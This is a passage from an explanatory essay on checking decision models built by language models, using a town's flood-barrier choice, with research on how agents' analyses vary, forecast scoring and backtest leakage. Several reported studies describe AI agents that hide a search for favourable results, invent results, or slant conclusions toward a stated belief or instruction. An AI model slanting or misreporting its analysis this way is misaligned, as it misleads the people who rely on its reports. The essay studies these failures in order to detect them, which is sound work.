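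3. *Screen.* A reviewer discards builds that fail tests the town wrote down beforehand, such as returning a cost of zero for doing nothing when p = 0. The reviewer should not see the recommendations yet, because unwelcome advice can easily start to look like a fault.
4. *Compare the recommendations as well as the numbers.* Builds that put p at 0.12 and 0.13 nearly agree about the river but give opposite advice, because the threshold is 0.125. Builds that put it at 0.15 and 0.30 disagree badly about the river, and both say buy.
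5. *Look for the choices that divide the builds.*

Suppose 20 of the 24 builds pass the screening and recommend the following:

| Options in the build | Buy the barrier | Raise the embankment | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier or nothing | 9 | not considered | 3 |
| Barrier, embankment or nothing | 1 | 7 | 0 |

The barrier ranked first in 10 of the 20 builds, more than any other option. But only eight builds included the embankment, and seven of those ranked it first. The town should ignore the overall count and ask an engineer what the embankment would cost.

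Rebuilding also exposes careless mistakes that vary from run to run. *Neurodata Without Boredom* (2026) tested how well agents reuse neuroscience data, and most of the agents' errors varied from run to run.

### How much the viewpoint and the language model matter

The best evidence comes from data analysis, where researchers can have many agents test one hypothesis on one dataset. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, did this with three datasets, including one that bears on whether soccer referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. The researchers crossed the datasets with four language models and five personas. One persona suspected that the hypothesis was false, one was neutral and one was convinced it was true. The other two were told to search for supporting results, and the more extreme of these was also told not to mention the search in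 its report.

Another language model then audited the full transcript of every run for faults such as inventing results or estimating the wrong quantity. Of 4,946 runs, 3,303 (67%) passed. The auditor rejected 21% of the sceptical persona's runs and 57% of the most extreme persona's.

The most extreme persona's runs supported the hypothesis 34 to 66 percentage points more often than the sceptic's, depending on the dataset. Most of this gap came from the instruction to search for support. Telling the language model only that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible made a modest difference. The audit narrowed the differences between personas but did not remove them.

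Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, found that a stated belief can be enough to change what an agent reports. They gave agents survey data from many countries and asked whether immigration affects support for the welfare state. Each agent's prompt included a short paragraph of pro- or anti-immigration opinion and an instruction to analyse the data rigorously. The agent then ran 100 versions of the analysis over ten rounds and chose one to report.

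The average gap between the two camps of agents' estimates was 72% as large as the gap between the estimates of human researchers with opposing views who had analysed the same survey. In the first round, the camps' results were nearly identical. The gap grew as the agents used earlier results to decide what to try next, and grew again when each agent picked its final result.

Newer coding agents behaved differently on the same question. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex 20 times under each prompt. A stated anti-immigration belief had no detectable effect on either agent's estimates or conclusions. The difference could be due to the newer language models, or to the fact that these agents did not have to work through ten rounds and report a single favourite. Twenty runs could also have missed a moderate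 effect.

Claude Code supported the hypothesis in 2 of 20 runs without an explicit instruction to select the results closest to it and in 18 of 20 with the instruction, although its estimates hardly changed. For Codex, the number of supporting runs rose from 3 to 5. Anyone who compared only the estimates would have missed the change in Claude Code's conclusions, so the town should also check that each build's written advice follows from its numbers.

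The choice of language model can matter as much as the prompt. Gao and Xiao had 150 Claude agents study ten years of trading in one large American fund. 87% of the agents running Claude Sonnet measured market efficiency with one family of statistics, while every agent running Claude Opus used another. Agents that measured trading volume in dollars typically found that it grew 6.1% a year, and those that measured it in shares found that it fell 4.6%. The Claude agents split between the two measures, but 34 of 35 Codex agents used shares. Someone who had used only Codex would have seen nearly all the agents agree that trading was falling.

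### Finding the choices that divide the builds

Miao and colleagues also pooled the analyses that their agents had tried, and kept the 4,392 that passed a review for major errors. About 71% had a negative estimate, meaning that more immigration went with less support for the welfare state. The choice of how to measure immigration mattered most. "Immigration" can reasonably mean either the number of immigrants living in a country (the stock) or the number arriving (the flow). With the other choices held fixed, using the stock cut the odds of a positive result to about a ninth, while using the flow raised them about fivefold.

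The town's brief also leaves "damage" open to interpretation. Suppose some builds include only repair bills, at 12m, and others add lost trade, for a total of 20m. With p × e at 0.12, the barrier would save 1.44m in the first case and 2.4m in the second. It costs 2m, so it would be worth building only in the second case, even though all the builds use the same assumptions about the river and the barrier.

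A reviewer who compares builds against a prepared checklist may miss such a choice. In *ForkSCOPE*, Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng (2026) had language models extract decisions directly from the code for 204 of Bertran and colleagues' soccer analyses and 19 analyses by human teams. The system grouped these decisions into "forks", each a question on which the analyses differed. It found 317 forks, 17 of which were both common and seriously contested. Of the most frequent decision points, 60% had no counterpart in Bertran and colleagues' list of categories.

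Between 7% and 9% of the decisions appeared in the code but not in the written report. This figure is uncertain because it roughly doubled when Balaji and colleagues used a different language model to read the reports. Still, the town should compare the builds' code or formulas and add to its checklist as it reads them.

In a narrower rebuild, Bertran and colleagues gave agents the documented method of one human team from the soccer study and let them fill in whatever it left open. The new estimates clustered around the team's own, so the undocumented choices mattered little. The town can likewise have agents build models from its assumption list. If those models still lead to different conclusions about the barrier, the list is missing something important.

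### From data analysis to guessed numbers

None of these experiments involved a decision model with guessed numbers. An agent with survey data can choose which countries to include, but not how people answered. The language model that builds the town's decision model chooses the values of p, e and the damage, so it can reverse the advice by writing 0.10 instead of 0.15. Its choices are also harder to audit. An auditor can reject an analysis that reports results the computer never produced, but a town without river records has no such grounds for rejecting 0.10 or 0.15.

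One of Miao and colleagues' tests is closer to the town's situation. They shuffled the immigration figures between countries and years, which removed any real link to people's opinions, so any remaining gap between the two camps could come only from the agents' choices. The camps still reached opposing conclusions, although the gap fell from 0.020 to 0.008.

However, a calculation with four inputs offers far fewer choices than a large survey, and a language model may default to 0.15 nearly every time. Builds of a decision model could therefore agree more closely than analyses of real data, even though less is known. The developers of Squiggle AI saw very different results from separate runs on the same question, but did not measure the differences. We can reasonably expect a decision model to depend on the prompt and the language model, but we can't infer how much from the 34 to 66 points.

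### Weighting the builds by how well they fit the data

If the builds are probabilistic programs and the town has some data, it can give more weight to the programs that fit better. Domke (2025), in *Large Language Bayes*, has a language model write N programs, m₁ to m_N, from the same description. Software runs each one on the data x and calculates its marginal likelihood, P(x | mₙ). The weight of program n is its share of the total:

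wₙ = P(x | mₙ) / [P(x | m₁) + … + P(x | m_N)]

The final answer about an unknown quantity z is the weighted average of the programs' answers:

P(z | x) ≈ Σ wₙ P(z | x, mₙ)

The result also depends on how often the language model writes each kind of program, because every copy in the sample adds to that kind's total weight.

Domke tested the method with 1,024 programs written by Llama 3.3 70B for most problems. In one problem, a user had recorded rain on 8 of 22 days, including the last three, and asked whether it would rain the next day. Many programs treated the days as independent and gave a probability near 8/22, or 0.36. Others let the chance of rain depend on the previous day's weather and gave about 0.67. The plain average of all the programs was 0.573. The weighted average was 0.793, almost entirely because of a single program that allowed for spells of several days. The weights favour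 programs that fit the data better, but they can make the answer depend on one program out of a thousand.

The opposite happened in a problem where a coin had landed heads 14 times out of 20, though the user was almost sure it was a standard penny. The two best-scoring programs got about 3.6% of the weight each. Several hundred programs with a stronger prior that the coin was fair got about 0.3% each, but together they had more total weight than the best two.

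On a harder problem about the amount of gold along a rod, only 192 of 16,384 programs ran with the smaller dataset and 71 with the larger. The weighted answer was sensible, and with the larger dataset it was clearly better than the plain average. The weights brought no obvious benefit on opinion polls and city temperatures. They can also do harm if a program's marginal likelihood is inflated, so the town should first check that every program is normalised.

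For the town's p, suppose eight of ten programs fix it at 0.15 and two fix it at 0.05. The town then finds the 40 ten-year records with one severe flood:

| Program's value of p | Programs | Probability of one flood in 40 | Weight of each program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 8 | 0.011 | 2% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 0.271 | 43% |

The weighted average of p is about 0.06, and the town should not buy.

Without the records, x is empty. Every program gives an empty dataset a probability of 1, so every weight is 1/N and the formula returns the plain average, 0.13. The advice is then to buy. This average only reflects how often the language model writes each number. If a new prompt made the model write 0.05 more often, the average would fall even though no one had learned anything about the river.

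Even with the records, the weights distinguish between programs only on matters the records give evidence about. Two programs that predict the same floods get the same weight, even if the barrier holds 90% of the time in one and 50% in the other.

### What agreement between builds is worth

If all 24 builds recommend the barrier, that is good evidence that the advice does not depend on the wording of one prompt. It is much weaker evidence that the advice is right, because the builders may share a mistake.

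A simple formula shows how misleading the spread can be. If each build's estimate has an error with standard deviation σ, and the errors of any two builds have correlation ρ, then the standard deviation among the builds is about

σ × √(1 − ρ)

With a correlation of 0.8, the same illustrative figure as for the invented personas, the spread is only 45% of σ. If the builds' values of p had a standard deviation of 0.03, the typical error would be nearly 0.07, enough to reverse the advice. Any positive correlation makes the spread smaller than the typical error, so the spread among valid builds is best read as a lower limit on the town's uncertainty. Builds with coding errors have to be screened out first, because they can widen the spread for reasons unrelated to the river.

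Repeated builds can all leave out the same approach. All 150 of Gao and Xiao's agents estimated market changes by fitting a straight-line trend. None tried a method based on relative changes, which 58% of human teams had used on similar questions. The agents' instructions may have steered them towards a trend, but every build of the town's decision model will also start from written instructions, which could steer it in the same way.

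Using language models from several companies helps, though perhaps less than one would hope. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts from GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions whose answers had since become known, and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. A surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction, so these figures overstate how many misconceptions the three models share.

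Questions with fixed right answers avoid that problem. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), nearly all pairs of language models gave the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict. This overlap was greater between more accurate models. Better language models make fewer mistakes, but when two of them are both wrong, the town is less likely to find out by comparing their answers.

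The town should keep the builds separate and settle disagreements with evidence about the river or the barrier, rather than let the builders discuss their differences until they agree. Gao and Xiao tested two forms of discussion between agents. Written reviews by other agents left the spread almost unchanged. Showing each agent the five top-rated reports cut the spread by 80% to 99% among agents that ended up using the same kind of measure, but largely through imitation. When measuring trading volume, 87% of the agents that had counted dollars switched to shares, while 68% of those that had counted shares switched to dollars.

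### Regenerating until the advice suits

Because rebuilding the model is easy, a user can also keep asking until the language model gives the desired advice. If only one build in ten recommends the barrier, an official who asks ten times has a 65% chance of getting at least one that does. The council then sees only that model and has no way of knowing about the other nine.

Even an honest official who expects the answer to be "buy" may take "don't buy" as a sign that the language model misunderstood, reword the brief and try again. The same official would probably have accepted "buy" at the first attempt.

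Reviewing the chosen build will often not reveal what depends on the builder. In Miao and colleagues' study, 86% of the agents' reports passed a review by another language model. Three human experts reviewed each of 40 reports, and a majority passed 31. The opposing conclusions came mostly from analyses that looked sound on their own.

Miao and colleagues propose comparing the reported result with a large set of alternatives. Their m-value is twice the share of alternatives that are at least as extreme in the same direction. Suppose the barrier saves 1.5m after its price in the official's build, and only 4 of 200 independent builds show a saving at least that large. The m-value is 2 × 4/200 = 0.04, so the official's build is unusual. Miao and colleagues applied the method to the human analyses of the immigration survey and found that 13.5% had m-values below 0.05, where 5% would be expected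 if they were typical of the agents' analyses. The full set of agents' analyses cost about $100.

A low m-value is a reason to examine a result more closely, but it does not prove that the result is wrong. A build that used the 40 river records to set p at 0.05 would look extreme beside 200 builds that guessed 0.15, even though it would be the best one. The m-value also depends on the prompts and language models used to build the alternatives, so whoever chooses them can make a favoured result look ordinary.

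A better protection is to settle the plan before the first build and report every build afterwards. The plan should give the number of builds, the exact prompts, the language models and the screening tests. Bertran and colleagues want analysts to disclose their prompts as routinely as their code and data. The town could leave a dated copy of the plan with someone who has no stake in the barrier. Its report should list the discarded builds with the reason for each. Otherwise the official can drop unwelcome builds as "invalid", or run the plan three times and report only the best run.

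The plan also needs a rule for making a decision from the builds. Alizadeh and colleagues found that Claude Code changed its verdict mainly because it left out such a rule. When instructed to find support, it stated no criterion in 12 of its 20 plans, and in at least 10 of those 12 runs it concluded that the hypothesis was supported. The town's rule might be not to buy the barrier while the builds disagree about it because of an unchecked assumption.

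Whoever judges the assumptions should do so before seeing which way each one shifts the advice. In a later system by Gao and Xiao, one agent lists the possible choices in a study and another rates each as valid, questionable or invalid before any estimate exists. Balaji and colleagues' viewer shows which forks account for the variation in results but hides which option leads to which result, so that users can't choose options to get the answer they want.

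If the town has a good reason to start again, such as a wrong price in the brief, it should record the correction and rerun all 24 builds, including the ones whose advice it liked.

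## Testing the decision model against outcomes

Another way to check the decision model is to wait and see what happens. Suppose the town buys the barrier based on the original numbers (p = 0.15 and e = 0.8), and these are exactly right. Buying turns out cheaper than doing nothing only if a severe flood comes and the barrier holds, which has a probability of 0.15 × 0.8 = 0.12. So there is an 88% chance that the town would have saved 2m by doing nothing, even though buying was the right decision.

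A good decision makes the best use of what the decision maker knew at the time, but its result also depends on luck. With enough outcomes, we can test the probabilities in a decision model, but not its values. For example, we can't learn from floods whether losing 20m is ten times as bad for the town as losing 2m.

### Scoring a probability

Forecasters mostly use two scores. Both compare a stated probability q with what happened, and lower is better:

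- Brier score: (q − o)², where o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not
- logarithmic score: −ln(q) if the event happens, −ln(1 − q) if it does not

For the town's flood, two rival forecasts would score as follows:

| Forecast | Brier, no flood | Brier, flood | Logarithmic, no flood | Logarithmic, flood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.0225 | 0.7225 | 0.163 | 1.897 |
| 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 0.051 | 2.996 |

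If no flood comes, the forecast of 0.05 does better on both scores. That happens 85% of the time when the true probability is 0.15, so a single outcome will usually favour the wrong forecast. Over many such towns, the correct forecast of 0.15 does better, with an average Brier score of 0.1275 against 0.1375. Both scores are proper, which *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) defines as giving the best expected score to the perfect forecast. A forecaster therefore expects to gain nothing by reporting a probability other than the one they believe. The logarithmic score penalises overconfidence much more heavily, since a forecast of zero for a flood that comes scores infinity.

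A calibration curve shows whether forecasts tend to be too high or too low. The reviewer groups many forecasts by stated probability, then plots each group's average forecast against the share of its events that happened. Good forecasts lie near the diagonal. The curve is usually summarized by the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between forecast and observed share, weighted by group size. This average can hide a large error in one group. Suppose floods follow 5 of 100 forecasts of 0.15 and 60 of 100 forecasts of 0.60. The expected calibration error is only 0.05, but the forecasts in the first group are too high by 0.10, which is enough to reverse the town's decision.

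Perfect calibration isn't enough either. If 15% of towns flood, a forecaster who gives every town a 15% chance of flooding is perfectly calibrated, but those forecasts don't help anyone decide which towns need a barrier.

Even a forecaster with a better Brier score may not give better advice. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) gives an example with two perfectly calibrated forecasters whose average Brier scores are identical. The first gives a probability of 0.5 two-thirds of the time and otherwise 0 or 1, equally often. The second gives 0.21 half the time and 0.79 the other half. If acting is worthwhile whenever the probability is above 0.25, following the first forecaster gains more (0.29 against 0.27, as a share of the loss that acting prevents), but if the threshold is 0.5, following the second gains more (0.14 against 0.08). The town's threshold is 0.125, so it should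 also check how much each forecaster's advice would have cost towns with a similar threshold.

### How many records it takes

Each ten-year record from a comparable town shifts the odds between p = 0.15 and p = 0.05. A flood multiplies the odds of 0.15 by 3, and a decade without one multiplies them by 0.85/0.95, or about 0.89. If 0.15 is true, the average shift per record is:

0.15 × ln(0.15/0.05) + 0.85 × ln(0.85/0.95) = 0.165 − 0.095 = 0.070 nats

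A nat is a unit of information based on natural logarithms. Moving from even odds to 20 to 1 takes ln(20), or 3.0 nats, so the town needs about 43 records. These could come from watching 43 comparable towns for a decade or one town for 430 years, so whether this one town floods provides very little of the evidence needed.

The figure of 43 records is also only an average. With 43 records, the odds reach 20 to 1 slightly less than half the time, because reaching them takes at least seven floods. About one time in ten, there are three or fewer floods, and the records favour the wrong value. The town's 40 records, with a single flood, were unusually clear, giving odds of about 25 to 1 for 0.05.

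Distinguishing a p of 0.15 from one of 0.12 would take about 750 records. Those two values lie on opposite sides of the threshold, so no realistic test against outcomes could settle whether to buy. But a mistake that small costs little. If p is really 0.12, buying costs 2.48m on average and doing nothing costs 2.40m. If p is really 0.05, buying wastes 1.2m, but a test against outcomes can detect an error that large.

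As before, the records need to be independent, and 43 towns on one river would count as little more than one record. *What a Forecasting Leaderboard Can Establish* (2026) counts the sources of test items rather than individual items. It then calculates the smallest true difference that a test could detect with 80% probability, which is worth doing before collecting data.

### Getting evidence sooner

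Some variables in a decision model can be checked long before the main one. The price of the barrier is known once a quote arrives. The river's highest level is known every year, and events with a probability near one half are more informative per record than rare ones. Suppose one draft of the model puts the chance that the river tops four metres in a given year at 0.5, and another puts it at 0.3. If 0.5 is right, about 35 yearly records will typically favour it over 0.3 by 20 to 1, and many river gauges already have that many records. A draft that passes this test could still be wrong about the chance of the river topping five metres, because records of ordinary years contain little information about extreme ones.

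An inexpensive survey could have tested the Ayurvedic network's estimate that 53.4% of people have a high intention to see an Ayurvedic doctor. Surveying 400 real patients would measure that share to within about five percentage points.

The other way to get more evidence is to test the pipeline, meaning the fixed combination of prompts, language model and checks that produces the decision models. One town provides only one outcome, a severe flood or none. If a regional agency used the same pipeline for 300 towns on separate rivers, and the probability of a severe flood within a decade averaged 0.15, it should expect about 45 of the towns to flood in that time. If only 15 did, that would be strong evidence that the pipeline's probabilities are too high, and the agency could lower all of them.

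The answers to shorter-term questions are known within months. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) describes a system in which language models wrote 1,499 forecasting questions and later determined the answers. Human forecasters reviewed 149 of the questions and accepted about three-quarters, rejecting 8% outright as ambiguous or otherwise flawed. An agency could generate questions about river levels and repair costs this way, though somebody should check how the system determines the answers.

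A test of the pipeline applies only to questions like those in the test. In *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration* (2026), the choice of question accounted for 85.2% of the variation in Brier scores and the choice of language model for 0.5%. A good average score on elections and share prices is therefore weak evidence of accuracy on floods. A comparison of two methods should also use the same questions for both, since otherwise the one with the easier set will look better.

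Even then, luck can decide which forecaster scores better. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) shows that if two forecasters' probabilities typically differ by δ, the difference between their average Brier scores over N questions has a standard deviation below δ/√N. With δ = 0.1 and 100 questions, a gap of less than 0.02 could easily be chance. But a forecaster who is always off by 0.1 scores only 0.01 worse on average than one who knows the true probabilities, so telling them apart takes about 400 questions. Actual margins can be even smaller, as in the forecasting tournament that the paper's author had won by 0.002.

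### What to compare it with

A Brier score means little without other forecasts to compare it with. Of the 1,499 generated questions, 29% resolved as "yes", so anyone who answered 0.29 every time would have scored 0.21 without knowing anything about the questions. The town's pipeline should have to score better than forecasts based on the regional flood rate, a human analyst's forecasts, and the same language model's direct answers to the same questions. People tend to leave out the direct answers, but without them, a good score may be due to the language model's knowledge and not to the diagram.

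A forecast can improve a more accurate one by adding information it lacks. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026) distinguishes this from replacing the existing forecast. The regional rate might be more accurate overall, for example, while the language model's forecast still reflects which towns have a crumbling embankment. To test for this, the agency would keep the regional rate out of the prompt, then check whether combining the two forecasts scores better than the regional rate alone.

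The agency should fix the predictions and the standard for success beforehand. *Forecasting Brand Mentions in LLM Answers* (2026) does this for predictions of which brands a chatbot will name. In four of its tests, the main predictor had to beat three simple baselines on both the Brier and the logarithmic score, and all 162 answers had to be collected. The predictor passed all four tests. For the town, the dated record would hold the probability, the exact event, the deadline, the pipeline version and the name of whoever will judge the result.

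### When the language model already knows the answer

A backtest uses past events to avoid the wait for outcomes. The reviewer asks the pipeline to advise a real town as of 2015, then looks up what happened. But if that town flooded in 2019, the language model has probably read about it, and a flood probability of 0.4 would look like foresight even if it came from that knowledge. The knowledge can also affect the decision model's structure. For example, a draft may include "a jammed gate" as a variable because the language model read about the public inquiry into the jammed gate.

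*Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) sets out the basic test, which is whether an event resolved before the language model's training cut-off. If it did, the language model may recall the result; otherwise, it has to reason. Telling it to ignore information from later dates does not work, according to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), because language models cannot reliably identify the date of what they learned. Web search brings the problem back even for a language model with an early cut-off, since pages often carry the wrong date.

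The best backtests therefore use events from after the language model's training cut-off and apply several filters to keep out later information. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, used questions from after the models' stated cut-offs. He filtered searches by date, had a language model screen the results, cut off data series at the forecast date and blocked the sites that publish the answers. An audit still found later information in 1.5% of the search results that passed the filters. *TEMPO* (2026) lists attempts to keep such information out of the language models themselves, by making them unlearn facts or by training them only on text from before a given date.

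Even without a language model, revised data can leak later information into a backtest, as the title of *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts* (2026) suggests. If an engineer corrected the 2014 river levels in 2020, a backtest for 2015 should use the uncorrected levels.

Fresh questions avoid these problems, but a reviewer often has to choose between a large test that may leak answers and a clean one that is too small. An early claim that an AI system had matched the best human forecasters rested on a backtest, with a Brier score of 0.108 against 0.111. *AI forecasting in 2026* notes that the live part of that evaluation covered only 64 markets, too few to distinguish the system's accuracy from the market's.

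### When the advice changes the outcome

Buying a barrier does not change how high the river rises, so the town can still score p afterwards. The 20m is harder to score because, once the barrier is up, nobody will see what a flood would have done without it. Zhang and Coston found the same gap in the child-welfare records. The town should record a forecast for each option and score only the forecast for the option it took.

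People's responses to advice can also make the forecast behind it look wrong. Suppose the water authority sees p = 0.15 and digs a relief channel upstream, which cuts the risk to 0.05. The forecast will then look three times too high. If the agency adjusts its pipeline to remove this apparent error, the next authority will see a lower number and may not dig. Each forecast should include its assumptions about other people's actions, and the reviewer should set aside cases where those assumptions failed.

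Pooling data from many towns does not solve this problem, because the towns that buy barriers are the ones most at risk. Towns with barriers could therefore suffer more damage than towns without them, even if every barrier worked. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) describes the same problem with elections: a bad economy may help the opposition win and then continue, so the economy does worse after opposition victories even though they did nothing to harm it. A programme with more applicants than barriers could choose which towns get them by lottery, and the difference in damage between the towns that got barriers and those that did not would then be due to the barriers.

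Alexander reports that about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found AI systems significantly worse at conditional questions ("if X happens, will Y?") than at ordinary ones. This is an important weakness for decision models because every row of a conditional probability table is the answer to a conditional question. The town's 0.8, for example, is the answer to "if a severe flood comes, will the barrier hold?" The experts Alexander spoke to expect gradual improvement, and the institute is preparing a new test. To test causal forecasts, it is using a computer strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what follows.

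### How well language models forecast now

The best AI systems now forecast ordinary questions about as well as the best people. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. The leading system, from Cassi AI, searches for current information and combines several language models. The institute last collected human forecasts in 2024 and extrapolates from them, so the comparison becomes less reliable over time.

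*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on the forecasting site Metaculus. The professionals won by 0.26 points per question, a difference easily explained by chance (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, they had won by 20 points per question. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. A team of all 274 bots did far worse than the team of the best ten, so averaging whatever forecasts are available is risky.

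Much of this skill may come from market prices. For questions drawn from prediction markets, where people bet on events, ForecastBench shows entrants the current price. In *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous forum post, Dominus (2026) calculates that 442 entrants had scored worse than the price they were given and that none had clearly beaten it. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. Good Judgment has a stake in this because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the figure comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's own earlier work.

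There is no prediction market price for the town's flood, and the town's question runs for ten years, while many of these forecasting questions resolve within three months. Parity with superforecasters is therefore only weak evidence that p is 0.15, though it is a good reason to let the language model search for evidence before it gives p.

### Does an explicit structure forecast better?

The studies so far disagree. The most favourable is *LEAP* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which held the evidence fixed and changed only how the language model used it. In one condition, the model read all the evidence and gave a forecast in one pass. In the other, it read one item at a time and judged how strongly that item supported each outcome. Software then discarded items that repeated the same source and combined the model's judgments of the rest with a prior using Bayes' rule.

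| Language model | Brier, one pass | Brier, LEAP | Accuracy, one pass | Accuracy, LEAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 Fast | 0.297 | 0.192 | 63% | 71% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.274 | 0.210 | 65% | 69% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.264 | 0.252 | 59% | 61% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.233 | 0.234 | 63% | 65% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.231 | 0.237 | 62% | 64% |

On a smaller set of questions used for diagnosis, LEAP cut the expected calibration error from 0.184 to 0.088. Giving the one-pass method LEAP's prior closed only part of the gap. Without the prior, though, LEAP had a worse Brier score than the one-pass method. Part of the benchmark consists of looking up facts rather than forecasting.

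In the table, the worse a language model's one-pass forecasts were, the more LEAP improved them, and for the two best models it made no useful difference to the Brier score. Five language models are too few to prove anything, but the pattern fits the other main result.

Murphy compared Bayes' rule with a stronger alternative, an agent that keeps notes as it searches. After each step, the language model revises the notes, which contain a current probability, the evidence on each side and the open questions. In the Bayes' rule versions, a language model rated from 0 to 10 how typical each search result would be if the event were going to happen and if it were not, and the ratio of the two ratings updated the odds. Murphy tuned these versions on the same 80 questions he used for the comparison, which gave them an unfair advantage. He scored the forecasts with the Brier Index, 100 × (1 − √Brier),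 where higher is better. The agent's own estimates still scored highest at 70.4, compared with 65.7 for the best Bayes' rule version and 63.1 for the starting probabilities alone.

Keeping notes, a looser form of structure, did help two of the three models. On the full set of 400 questions, it raised the index by 3.0 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2.0 for Gemini 3 Flash, but did not raise it for GPT-5.4. Murphy's complete system also beat a baseline that used market prices and historical frequencies, without a language model, by 3.4 points. None of the other three systems he tested beat that baseline significantly.

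Other positive results are weaker evidence. *CHAIN* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a graph of causes improved calibration, Brier score and accuracy over existing methods. But one of those methods, asking GPT-4o-mini directly, had an average Brier score of 0.269 on four data sets, which is worse than the 0.25 from always answering 0.5. *Causal Graph based Event Reasoning using Semantic Relation Experts* (2025) found that a causal graph beat GPT-4's direct answers, but on questions published in 2021, which GPT-4's training data may have covered. ANCHOR's network beat direct answers from the same language model by 0.61 to 0.47, but Qiu and colleagues scored both against people's judgments, not events. *Using Probabilistic Programs to Train Inductive Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) even treats the output of programs written by a language model as the correct answer.

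Programs that learn from plentiful data have a better record. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025) describes AI-written programs for forecasting COVID-19 hospital admissions in the United States. Fourteen of these programs beat the official combined forecast in a retrospective three-week test. The test covered 624 combinations of date, horizon and place, but only three starting dates in one epidemic. The programs also had a long series of admissions to learn from, and the town has no such series for its floods.

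Better forecasts don't necessarily lead to better decisions. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, Guo (2026) had four leading language models forecast all 104 matches and place a virtual $100 bet on each. The models chose the same favourite in 92% of matches, and none beat the market's Brier score. Yet their returns ranged from a loss of 18% to a gain of 10%. Luck could explain much of that range, since the average return on 104 even-money bets has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. Differences in how the models turned probabilities into bets could explain some of it too.

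A short search found no study in which someone acted on advice from a decision model written by a language model and the result was recorded. DeLLMa's fruit and stock questions come closest. They use real prices, but no farmer or investor acted on the answers, and each set of questions covers only one period. An agency that advises on many small decisions, such as which pumps to service before winter, could run such a study within a year. It would randomly assign each case to get either a decision model or a direct answer from the same language model, then compare what each group spent and lost.

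## Whether formal presentation earns more trust than it should

A council usually has to act on a decision model years before anyone can check its probabilities against outcomes. Until then, council members judge the model partly by how it looks. A common worry is that diagrams, equations and decimals make advice seem more authoritative than its content justifies. If so, "expected costs are 3.0m without the barrier and 2.6m with it" would persuade the council more than "a flood is unlikely, but it would cost far more than the barrier", even if both rest on the same guess.

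Some of the extra trust would be deserved, because the first version gives readers two figures to check. A fair test therefore has to make the presentation look more rigorous without adding information.

### Equations, decimals and graphs

In *The Nonsense Math Effect*, Eriksson (2012) asked 200 people with postgraduate degrees and experience of reading research to judge the quality of the research in two published papers from their abstracts. One paper was in evolutionary anthropology and the other in sociology. Eriksson had added a sentence to one of the abstracts, with an equation from an unrelated paper that made no sense in its new place. Readers tended to rate the abstract with the equation higher.

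Readers with degrees in mathematics, science, technology or medicine did not show this effect, presumably because they were more likely to ask what the equation was for. A formula might impress members of a town council, though probably not one who is an engineer. But Eriksson's readers were rating abstracts online with nothing at stake, and a council with 2 million to spend might read more carefully.

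Decimals have a similar effect. *Show Me the Numbers* (Jerez-Fernandez, Angulo and Oppenheimer, 2014) found that people assume whoever gives a more precise estimate is more confident in it. That inference is sensible between people, since a hydrologist who says 0.147 instead of "about 0.15" normally has a reason. It fails for a decision model because the extra digits come from the arithmetic. A language model can enter round guesses and the software can still return a result like 53.4%.

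Too much precision can also put people off. In *The Too-Much-Precision Effect* (2016), Loschelder, Friese and colleagues studied opening offers in negotiations over houses, jewellery, cars and salaries. More precise offers influenced amateurs more. With experts, precision helped up to a point and then backfired, because they took a very exact offer as a sign of incompetence. A hydrologist would probably see a flood probability of 0.1473 the same way.

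The evidence on graphs is weaker. Tal and Wansink (2016), in *Blinded with Science*, gave people a text about a new drug and showed some of them a simple bar chart that repeated a figure from the text. Of those who saw only the text, 68% believed the drug worked, compared with 97% of those who also saw the chart. Dragicevic and Jansen (2018), in *Blinded with Science or Informed by Charts?*, repeated the experiment four times with a total of 623 people and could not reproduce the result. Text with the chart was no more persuasive than text alone, and sometimes less. The chart seemed to help people understand the figure slightly better, so a council has little reason to ban charts.

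These experiments support a limited version of the worry. Irrelevant mathematics can impress readers who can't evaluate it, and people can take precision as a sign of confidence, but neither result shows that a diagram of the town's problem would mislead anyone.

### Why officials under scrutiny like numbers

People who present a decision model may also want its authority for themselves. Porter's history *Trust in Numbers* (1995) argues that officials adopt strict quantitative rules mainly when outsiders distrust them, and that experts whose position is secure prefer to rely on their own judgement. In Porter's account, the elite corps of French state engineers calculated costs and benefits but kept considerable discretion over how to use the results.

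The US Army Corps of Engineers was in a weaker position. The Flood Control Act of 1936 allowed federal flood projects only if their benefits exceeded their costs, and railways, power companies and rival agencies had reasons to dispute the Corps's figures. The Corps responded with increasingly uniform rules for counting benefits. Porter calls quantification "a way of making decisions without seeming to decide".

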